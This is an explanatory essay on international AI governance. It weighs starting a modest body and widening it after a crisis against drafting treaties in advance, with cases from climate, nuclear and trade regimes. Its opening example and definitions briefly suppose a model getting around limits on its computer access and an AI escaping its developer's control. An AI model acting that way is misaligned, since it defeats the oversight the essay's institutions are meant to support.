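# Founding a Narrow International AI Body Designed to Grow After Future Crises

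## What a narrow AI body would be, and what exists in late 2026

Governments manage several technologies jointly through international organizations. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards for flight, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does the same for telephone and data networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Artificial intelligence has no equivalent with comparable reach. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, and the American and Chinese governments are rivals. Officials and researchers disagree about whether to found an international body for AI and how much power to give it. One proposal is for governments to found a body with modest powers, the most they will accept today. Its supporters expect governments to add to those powers once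 a serious AI incident has changed their minds.

A narrow body would gather evidence about what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, receive incident reports, and set standards for testing. It could not license developers, inspect their data centres or order anyone to stop. Suppose a company finds that a model under test can get around the limits on its computer access. The company's government would report this to the body, whose staff would compare the case with others, warn member states and perhaps add a test to the standard set. The decision to delay the model would stay with that government, whereas a body with strong powers could send its own inspectors or refuse a licence.

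### How treaties create a body and change it

An international organization's mandate is the set of tasks and powers its member states have given it. For most such organizations, a treaty sets out the mandate. After signing the treaty, each state must ratify it, or formally consent to be bound, usually after approval at home. The treaty binds the states that have accepted it once it enters into force, normally after a set number of ratifications. This can take a long time. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. Nearly two years later, according to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

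A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, such as protocols to the treaty. Governments agreed on a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and on the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialized countries, in 1997. Each protocol needs its own ratifications, so a state can accept the framework and refuse a protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention but never ratified Kyoto.

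Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, recommends this two-step form for AI in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang prefers it because the IAEA's founding treaty took years to conclude and members with different interests often deadlock. With a framework and protocols, obligations can increase as agreement grows.

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger plain while leaving time to act, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and doing limited damage before engineers shut it down. A policy window is a short period in which a major policy change is politically possible. The plan to start small assumes that a warning shot will open a policy window, and that an existing body will be better able to use it than a conference starting from nothing.

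An international body can grow in three ways. It can take on more tasks, as when an organization that publishes assessments starts to collect incident reports too. It can gain stronger powers over a task it already has, as the IAEA did when its inspectors got wider access in the states that accepted its Additional Protocols. Or it can admit more members. These changes can happen separately, and admitting members can make it harder to strengthen the body's powers, because each new member is one more government whose agreement a stronger mandate may require. People who hope to widen a body after a crisis mostly want it to gain stronger powers, such as the power to inspect data centres, which new members alone do not bring.

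### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly established both of the UN's new AI bodies through one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, and no state had to ratify anything.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their main product is an annual report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly wanted the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The Assembly also gave the panel no right to demand information from companies or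 test their models.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts at most two days and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments launched it on 25 September 2025 (IISD, *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*), and the first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as an urgent case for guardrails, with evidence of human rights violations and increased harms to children and women.

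The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that the Dialogue received no new regular budget. It also describes the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format in which participants exchange practices and do not draft treaties.

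The founding text barely provides for growth. Its last paragraph leaves open whether the two bodies will even continue. The Assembly "may" decide that when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which both bodies come, at the session that begins in September 2027. The one earlier opportunity is in the consultations among governments that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must hold. Governments will try to agree there on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, and the results will feed into the review.

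Camelli and de Mooij would use that opening to prepare a roadmap with six annexes that governments could negotiate one by one. One annex would be a common framework for testing frontier models, with thresholds above which developers must disclose information. Another would compare options for a future institution. The forum would grow by taking on new tasks, which would require some willingness to turn a forum that governments designed for talking into one that produces agreements.

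The Assembly could also add tasks by passing another resolution, which is quicker than amending a treaty. However, such resolutions do not bind states on matters like this, so the Assembly can ask the panel for more reports but cannot require a government to let the panel's members into a laboratory. The Assembly also limited both bodies to the non-military domain.

### The network of testing institutes

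The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI models or study how to test them. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

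In the founding text, a mission statement of a few paragraphs, the members committed to work together on research, testing and guidance and to involve other countries. They have since run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare methods. This work is the closest thing at present to an international source of testing standards, but it has no legal force. The mission statement sets out no procedure for growth, and one is hardly necessary because the members can take up new work whenever they agree to. They can drop work just as easily, and a change of government in one member country may be enough to make that happen.

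### The organization in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its treaty on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States and the members of the European Union did not sign.

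Representatives of five more states, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam, were in Beijing on 31 July to sign the agreement, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

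Magliveras (2026), a professor at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes range from spreading access to AI to jointly addressing its risks. Its functions under Article 3 include matching supply and demand for AI among members, building capacity, aligning technical standards and governance rules, and encouraging open-source development. They cover only civilian AI, and the list does not include licensing, inspecting or collecting incident reports. WAICO therefore has narrow powers but a very wide subject matter, almost the reverse of a body that does a few safety tasks in depth.

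A Council of all members makes the decisions. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a quorum. The Council aims for consensus, but if it can't reach one, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would carry a decision among 29 members, and that one vote would be enough if only three states had joined. Both figures look slightly too low. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. With three members the quorum is two, and both would have to vote in favour unless one abstained. The underlying concern still holds, because an organization with "World" in its name could begin work with three members and make decisions with two of them present.

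The agreement leaves room for growth in membership and scope. Any state may apply to join under Article 10, subject to the Council's approval, and the nine further signatures between July and November show that membership can expand quickly. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies as it sees fit, and the function of aligning "governance rules" is broad enough to cover much new work, including testing standards. The basis for stronger powers is less clear. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, but cites no article that would let the Council impose them on a member that objects.

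Huang's essay, which appeared eight days after the signing in Shanghai, uses the name WAICO for a much stronger body than the one the governments agreed to. In Huang's design, WAICO would set binding safety standards, monitor compliance and add protocols over time.

Outside observers doubt that WAICO's main purpose is to make rules. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, Veronika Blablová says WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries of the Global South. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 considers it more significant, because Chinese approaches can become normal practice there before members carry them into other forums. Either way, the members joined for access to technology and training,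 and it isn't obvious that an AI accident would make them want an inspectorate in Shanghai.

So existing organizations do only parts of the narrow body's work. The UN panel gathers evidence and the network of institutes works on testing, but none of the founding texts makes anyone responsible for receiving incident reports. The United States belongs to the network but not to WAICO, while China belongs to WAICO but not to the network. Only the UN has both as members, and its AI bodies do the least technical work of their own.

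### The proposals of autumn 2026

In August 2026 Magliveras wrote that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The next month, on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He asked instead for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also said that the world may need a new institution to set common technical standards for AI, and named the ITU and the IAEA as examples. The ITU's technical recommendations are voluntary, whereas the IAEA sends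 inspectors, and he did not say which of them an AI institution should resemble. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework at the same session.

In the same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. According to Garekar, the signatories want binding international oversight of frontier AI models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. Singapore also signed. Binding oversight goes further than Singapore's own proposal, since a narrow body lacks that power, but the declaration is weaker in form because it creates no institution or legal duty.

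The most recent call came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), which carries an AFP report, lists shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight as the proposed starting point. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The speech did not define how strong the oversight would be, but the rest of the proposal comes close to the narrow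 body in the opening example. It includes incident reports, which no existing body has the task of collecting.

One obstacle is that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not yet chosen a successor when the summit met. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, also asks mainly for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, which is closer to WAICO's agenda than to a testing regime. In Washington, President Trump settled in September for a voluntary code of conduct with American technology executives, and AFP's reporter judged international regulation unrealistic while the United States and China compete for the lead. However, the one-year deadline falls close to the UN's review of its panel and Dialogue, so governments will have a meeting where they can respond.

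### Four positions

People who want international governance of AI draw different conclusions from this situation.

- Advocates of a modest start, among them supporters of a proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency, would found a body now with the powers that governments will accept and widen its mandate after a crisis.
- Advocates of preparation would draft strong agreements in advance and keep them ready for governments to adopt in an emergency.
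- Advocates of strength from the start would hold out for a body that can inspect, license and halt AI development, because they expect a weak one to stay weak or to come too late.
- Opponents of founding a global body now would rely on national laws, existing organizations and smaller groups of states until governments know better what a global body should do.

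## The case for founding a modest body now and widening it later

Supporters of a modest start expect the most important governments to refuse an inspectorate or a licensing authority today, but think they might accept a narrow body. They argue that once it is running, its staff will gain expertise and governments will get used to reporting to it. When a serious incident makes governments want a stronger body, supporters expect them to turn to the one they already have, so founding a modest body now would make a strong one more likely later. Some of these steps have much better evidence than others.

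### What governments would accept today

Recent events suggest that governments won't give a new body strong powers for now. President Trump settled for a voluntary code, and even the Council of Europe's AI convention, which creates no inspectorate, has been slow to attract ratifications. Governments are reluctant in other fields too. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and warned that they often underestimate how much has changed since governments founded the organizations they are modelled on. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing organizations, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. This reluctance supports asking for little, though it also gives reason to doubt that governments will found a new body at all.

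Asking for too much can set cooperation back. Within five years of agreeing on the climate convention, governments went from a voluntary aim to binding emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol. In Copenhagen in 2009, they failed to agree on a second round of targets. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, suggest that the move to binding targets was too ambitious for such young institutions because governments had not had time to build trust. They recommend that each government make its own pledge and submit to review, with binding commitments as the eventual goal. The 2015 Paris Agreement took a similar form.

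### What a working body would gain

Bodansky and Diringer also explain that many international arrangements start with weak obligations and deepen later because governments often disagree at first about whether a problem is serious. When European and North American states adopted a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, they agreed on little about acid rain, so they provided for monitoring and research but set no limits. The results later helped persuade them to adopt detailed protocols on one pollutant after another. A narrow AI body that pooled test results and incident reports could likewise help governments reach agreement on disputed risks such as loss of control.

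Trust takes longer to build. European governments adopted their human rights convention in 1950 and took eight years to set up the court that applies it. The court decided its first case in 1960 and first found a violation in 1968, 18 years after the treaty. It was weak at first, and many governments declined to accept its jurisdiction, as the convention allowed. It later became strong. By 2010 all of them had accepted its jurisdiction, and it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year.

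A working body can also acquire powers its founders never wrote down. Members of the convention on trade in endangered species set up a standing committee in 1979. The committee later recommended trade suspensions against countries that persistently broke the rules, although the treaty does not specifically provide for this.

Another reason to begin early is that building scientific expertise takes years. Maas and Villalobos cite Roberts, who criticizes proposals for an AI version of the UN's climate panel. Roberts argues that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the climate panel, that AI has no such foundation, and that AI governance may therefore be too immature for a similar panel. A supporter of starting now could answer that the groundwork will take years whenever it begins, so it should begin soon.

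Bodansky and Diringer stress that institutions can also stall or go backwards. For climate, they recommend gradual growth only because they think it is the most politically promising course. They write that a faster course would be worth pursuing if it were possible.

### From a crisis to stronger powers

After an accident, leaders want to act within weeks. An existing body already has staff, records and a scheduled meeting, while a new one would first need a treaty, a headquarters, a director and a budget. A body that already receives incident reports could also establish what went wrong and whether similar accidents had happened elsewhere. Without those findings, each government might dismiss the accident as one company's mistake.

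The historical evidence for this approach is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In the cases that Bodansky and Diringer describe, institutions mostly grew because they had earned governments' trust through their record. In one case that does involve an emergency, the UN Security Council responded successfully to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and some people expected a new era of collective security. The Council's authority declined over the following decade, and weakened further when the United States decided to invade Iraq in 2003 without its explicit authorization. An existing body can therefore gain authority in a crisis and lose it when governments' interests diverge. Some crises can also make it harder for a body to grow, as the 2008 financial crisis did by making governments less willing to take on climate commitments.

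### The proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency

On 6 July 2026, as the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. Four days earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed a forum led by the United States without mentioning the UN. Chesterman and Hall thought his proposal was better than leaving every country to improvise, but they wanted an institution in which all countries have a voice.

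The proposed agency would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for safety testing, model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. It would help governments that lack the staff to regulate AI, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It could build on the existing network of testing institutes and extend its work to countries that cannot afford an institute. It would not be a world government for AI, nor would it "license every model". That wording leaves room for licensing a few of the most dangerous models, but the proposal does not include this.

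Chesterman and Hall would have a coalition start the body, because waiting for every state to agree would mean paralysis. They name the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as governments with the interest and capacity to do so. Scientific institutions, civil society and willing companies would also take part. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but neither could delay the start. They see the main conflict as between public authorities and private companies, a conflict that governments on both sides of the geopolitical divide face.

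Members of a coalition like this could usefully test models on sale in their own markets, compare accidents and train regulators. But they would know much less about systems still in development in the United States and China, and would depend on what the companies and the two absent governments chose to share.

Chesterman and Hall want the design completed before a crisis. They think today's public concern is useful but may fade, and that governments that wait until after the first AI disaster to build serious institutions will already have failed. They therefore disagree with anyone who would accept a weak body because a disaster will strengthen it. However, the agency they describe could not stop a dangerous project, and they do not explain how it would gain that power before a disaster, saying only that the coalition would build legitimacy over time.

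### Other routes from small to large

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses nearly the same name, International AI Agency, for a body that would end up with inspectors. Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, describes five phases:

1. National testing institutes evaluate the new generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and test models together.
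3. Governments turn the methods they agree on into common safety standards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to check compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised and with independent findings, and then by trying out remote monitoring of computing use.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The joint tests that the network of institutes has run since 2024 belong to the second phase. The later phases require governments to accept outside checks, a requirement that has met resistance in earlier proposals for an AI inspectorate.

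Belfield sees the IAEA as an encouraging precedent. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but its inspections are now intrusive and widely respected. An AI body would face pressure to grow even without a disaster, because governments would want to know that rivals were not undercutting them and companies would prefer one set of tests to a dozen. Belfield adds a stronger incentive, a separate agreement that would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified the state's regulation. He acknowledges that this may take years or decades. The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous, visible data centres, and he says the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to do without them.

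An organization can also start small by limiting its subject. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025), Judit Bayer, a legal scholar at the Budapest Business School, proposes an organization solely to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. The treaty would leave out human rights and other contested values so that every government could sign. Optional protocols and new branches could take up other subjects later. The organization would be fairly ambitious within its one subject, with a warning and oversight system for the most advanced AI, basic safety requirements and a procedure for responding when a system misbehaves.

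Bayer thinks agreement is possible because the catastrophe seems distant, so governments do not feel they are giving up much. If that is right, a near miss could help agreement by making governments more worried, but it could also hinder it by showing them exactly what a rule would cost their own companies.

### Framework conventions for AI

A framework convention builds the expectation of growth into the treaty. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, list nine possible protocols under three aims:

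- To spread the benefits of AI, protocols could cover access to the technology, global public goods and benefit sharing.
- To reduce global risks, protocols could cover public safety, concentration of power, manipulation and military uses.
- To make decisions about AI more inclusive, protocols could cover legitimate decision-making and a worldwide dialogue about future systems.

The public safety protocol would be ambitious. Low-risk AI would need no international rules. Developers of riskier systems would need licences based on common standards, and only a joint international laboratory could build the very risky ones. Governments would prohibit systems that pose an extreme risk until adequate safety measures existed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to adopt this protocol as soon as possible, perhaps starting with a core group. They use two steps to organize a large agenda and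 do not propose waiting for a crisis before taking the second.

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine whether a framework treaty suits AI at all. Its main attraction is that rivals can sign it while they still disagree about details. Without a framework treaty, they expected a split between an American-led agreement on model safety and a Chinese-led agreement offering the Global South a share of the benefits. China later proposed WAICO, whose membership and purposes match their forecast of a Chinese-led agreement quite well. A framework also lets governments postpone detailed rules until they understand the technology better. A single detailed treaty could lock in today's mistakes for decades, because treaties are so hard to amend.

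The drawback of starting with a modest body is that widening it can take years. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention did, and the two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The main exception is the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force within months of its parent ozone convention. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's explanation for the usual delay. Governments choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and they are still deadlocked when they start on the first protocol. In the meantime, some of them treat the framework's vague duties as the most they need to do.

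Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention. It would set specific duties and a means of verification wherever governments already agree, possibly including bans on certain very dangerous systems, and leave the rest for later. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets or to AI technology depend on compliance. If full verification proved impossible, governments could start with a basic system that the members' regular conference could develop without a new protocol. Deadlines would make a stalemate more embarrassing but might not end it, because members would be obliged only to negotiate, not to agree.

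### Why governments sign what they can revise

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos gives a more general reason for leaving terms open. She argues that governments often cannot foresee how an agreement will distribute gains and losses. A government may refuse to sign a permanent agreement that would probably benefit it, because it could be stuck with a bad bargain. If the agreement expires or comes up for renegotiation after some years, members can see how it has worked and adjust it. Renegotiation takes time and effort, so this is worthwhile only when the uncertainty is large enough.

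As a hypothetical example, suppose a government sees a 70 per cent chance that a duty to report AI incidents will bring it a gain of 10, and a 30 per cent chance that the duty will expose its companies' secrets and cause a loss of 30. Under a permanent treaty, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the government stays out. If it can renegotiate after five years and limit the possible loss to 10, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and it signs.

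Koremenos's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons were reluctant to renounce them for ever, so the negotiators gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson calls flexibility the most important feature of the climate agreements and examines how far uncertainty explains it.

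The argument fits AI, where nobody knows how burdensome a testing duty will be in five years. But it is better at explaining why governments would join than whether they would later strengthen the body. Members can use a revision to loosen the terms as well as tighten them, and the 1995 decision made the existing nuclear duties permanent without adding any to the treaty. A body designed to grow may even deter governments from joining if they expect a crisis to lead to inspections they cannot refuse. Founders could reassure them with a veto or a right to opt out, but members could use a veto to block the expansion, and an opt-out would let the most important states avoid it.

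### Whether weak beginnings lead to strong institutions

George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom made the main scholarly case against weak beginnings in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). They were responding to scholars who thought taking part in an international institution changes what governments want. On that view, founders should admit nearly every state, keep the first commitments soft, decide by near-unanimity and avoid penalties. Members would then talk, learn from one another and gradually accept stronger commitments.

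Two years earlier, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) had tested this advice on 50 environmental agreements. Downs used published accounts of each agreement's effects to measure its depth, meaning how much its members' behaviour had changed since they signed it. Depth was closely correlated with strength of enforcement (0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match). He then compared 14 agreements that had all the recommended features at signing with seven that started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement and admitted others later.

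The median small, strict agreement was 53 per cent deeper than the median weak, inclusive one. Nearly a third of the weak agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after Downs allowed for the number of members, so it did not arise simply because small groups agree more easily. The strict agreements still grew, increasing their membership by an average of 308 per cent, which would take a group of 10 states to about 41.

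Downs also doubted that discussion is the usual reason governments change their minds, and gave more weight to costs. The United States pushed for strong ozone rules after its chemical companies had developed substitutes for the banned substances and so had a reason to lobby for a treaty. That may help explain why the Montreal Protocol followed its framework so quickly and why its members could keep tightening it. For AI, it suggests that a cheap way to verify what a data centre is doing might achieve more than years of meetings.

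Downs's figures deserve some caution, since he called his measure of depth crude and a comparison of 14 agreements with seven can show only a rough pattern. Governments also tend to choose weak designs for problems on which they disagree, and they would probably have made less progress on those problems under any design. Adjusting for the number of members does not remove this bias. A founder needs to know what the same governments would have achieved by holding out for a strict agreement, and in some of the 14 cases they might have reached no agreement at all.

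The cases in Bodansky and Diringer show that an institution that starts weak can grow stronger, although they are only examples and don't show how often this happens. World trade rules began in the 1940s as a provisional agreement among 23 countries, with no organization and no procedure for settling disputes. Half a century later, governments created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings bind its members. Downs uses the same history to show the drawbacks of weakness, since for many years the losing side could veto a ruling and violations were numerous. Both accounts can be right. The European Union is closer to Downs's model, since it began with deep commitments among a few countries and added members later.

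Chesterman and Hall's agency would start with a coalition, like the strict agreements in Downs's comparison, but with soft duties, like the weak ones, so his results do not directly predict how it would fare. A greater concern is his condition that starting with a small group makes sense only if that group can achieve something substantial without the states that stay out. A treaty against missile-defence research among countries that do none would accomplish very little. A coalition without the United States and China could still share evidence, but it would have trouble restraining frontier AI. Belfield's rule on chip imports would make a small, strict group worth joining, but it builds on American export controls and so would need the United States from the beginning.

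## The case for drafting agreements in advance and adopting them after an emergency

Like supporters of a modest start, advocates of preparation expect governments to reject strong rules until a serious accident, but they would draft agreements before building institutions. Diplomats and technical experts could finish a protocol before an emergency so that states can adopt it quickly afterwards.

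The fullest version of this argument comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call their approach second-best. They would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong, but think this is close to impossible at present.

### Why a crisis might break the deadlock

The United States can regulate its AI companies at home at any time, so it has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' training processes or to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Many other governments depend on one of the two for technology and prioritize access to it over regulation. Regulators also lack money and information. The European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates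 put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could make inaction cost more than agreement. They examine three past crises to see when this happens.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, turned the Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and agreed on higher capital requirements for banks. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis hurt them too.

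In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted British hospitals until an independent researcher stopped it by registering an internet domain. The British government then centralized its response to cyberattacks. Little changed internationally, because no institution was responsible for an international response. Governments had already developed norms on what states may not do in cyberspace by 2015, although Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying them.

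COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count and still produced no strong international system. The World Health Organization could not compel governments to do anything, scientific advice became a political issue, and governments argued over the virus's origin. The pandemic agreement that followed contains few binding commitments on vaccine access or on funding for preparation.

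Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response of 2008 succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- The harm was symmetric, meaning that all the major economies suffered together and none could treat the crisis as a rival's problem.
- Institutions with the capacity to respond already existed.
- Officials understood the cause and could describe it in the same terms.
- A few authorities could act quickly without going through the usual vetoes.

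They add that reforms last only if governments and companies still have reasons to support them once the emergency is over.

One success and two partial or complete failures cannot show which of these conditions matters most. An AI accident might also meet few of them. If a model escaped from an American company, the situation could resemble COVID-19 more than the 2008 financial crisis, because the harm could fall mainly on other countries, the company would hold most of the evidence, and Chinese and American officials might well disagree about the cause.

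The three cases also provide little evidence about treaties drafted in advance, since Wilkinson and colleagues describe no such treaty that governments adopted in response. The main lesson of the cases is that crises strengthen existing institutions, which supports founding a modest body now at least as much as it supports writing drafts.

### What an off-the-shelf agreement needs

Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for an agreement that governments could take "off the shelf" after a crisis. First, states must settle its scope and functions beforehand. In the first full draft, they should agree on the main duties, the wording, how to implement the agreement and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. Second, the text must be adjustable. It should consist of modules that governments can choose to fit the crisis, with a procedure for later amendments. Third, the people who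 implement it must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, alone or alongside new ones.

The first requirement is hard to reconcile with the deadlock. If Washington and Beijing can agree now on the main duties of an AI treaty, they are less deadlocked than the argument assumes, and if they can't, the draft will leave those duties unsettled. Wilkinson and colleagues partly answer this by separating drafting from commitment. Governments can have officials draft a text but put off the hardest questions, including enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty, until they decide whether to approve it. But those questions would also take the longest to settle in an emergency.

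Some preparation needs no treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border incidents.

The reasoning resembles an older theory by the American political scientist John Kingdon about how governments take up new policies. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A policy window opens when a problem and the politics favour change, and people who already have a solution try to attach it to the problem before the window closes. On this account, a disaster makes a problem prominent and may change the politics, but it does not provide a solution.

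In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm applies Kingdon's theory to American laws. Within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. A commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack of 2020 came to light, and Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. A treaty is harder to pass than a national law because each government has to agree separately, so international cases are a better test.

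### Chernobyl and the IAEA's guidelines

Work on nuclear emergencies began long before the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. The IAEA circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. They had limited success. Some European neighbours signed agreements with each other from 1977 onwards, but the IAEA Bulletin (1986) noted that a 1963 Nordic agreement was still the only one the agency had joined. Yet in a 1982 survey, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA that they might need outside help after a major radiation accident, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1985).

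Expert groups then wrote two sets of voluntary guidelines. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered who directs a foreign rescue team, who pays for it and who is liable for damage. The experts meant them partly as a model for treaties and partly as terms that two governments could quickly agree on during an emergency. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered when a state should warn its neighbours and what it should tell them. Soviet and American experts both took part in the group that wrote this second set in May 1984, a tense time in the Cold War.

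Less than a month after the accident, the IAEA's board asked for two binding agreements that would take both sets of guidelines into account. The agency's staff prepared working drafts, and experts from 62 countries turned them into finished conventions in four weeks. Governments adopted both on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident.

The negotiators of the convention on notification reused much of the guidelines' wording. The guidelines called for a report when radioactive material might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance", and the convention has the same test in nearly the same words. Under both texts, the report covers the facility, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring and the protective measures. The main change was that advice to neighbouring states became a duty for every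 state that joined.

Other parts of the guidelines were dropped, including the recommendation that neighbours plan for emergencies together and test their plans in exercises. When Iran's expert proposed mentioning advance planning in the notification convention, the American expert opposed it, according to the record of the experts' final meeting in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Argentina's expert complained that the convention did not require countries in the path of the radiation to report their own measurements, which would have helped others follow its spread. The Swiss and Dutch experts warned that "radiological safety significance" was undefined, so the state where the accident happened could decide for itself whether it had to report.

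The hardest dispute was over nuclear weapons, which the guidelines do not mention. Most delegations wanted states to report every kind of nuclear accident. Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons. The final text lets states report such accidents but does not oblige them to. Austria's expert called the overall result a compromise at a "comparatively low level".

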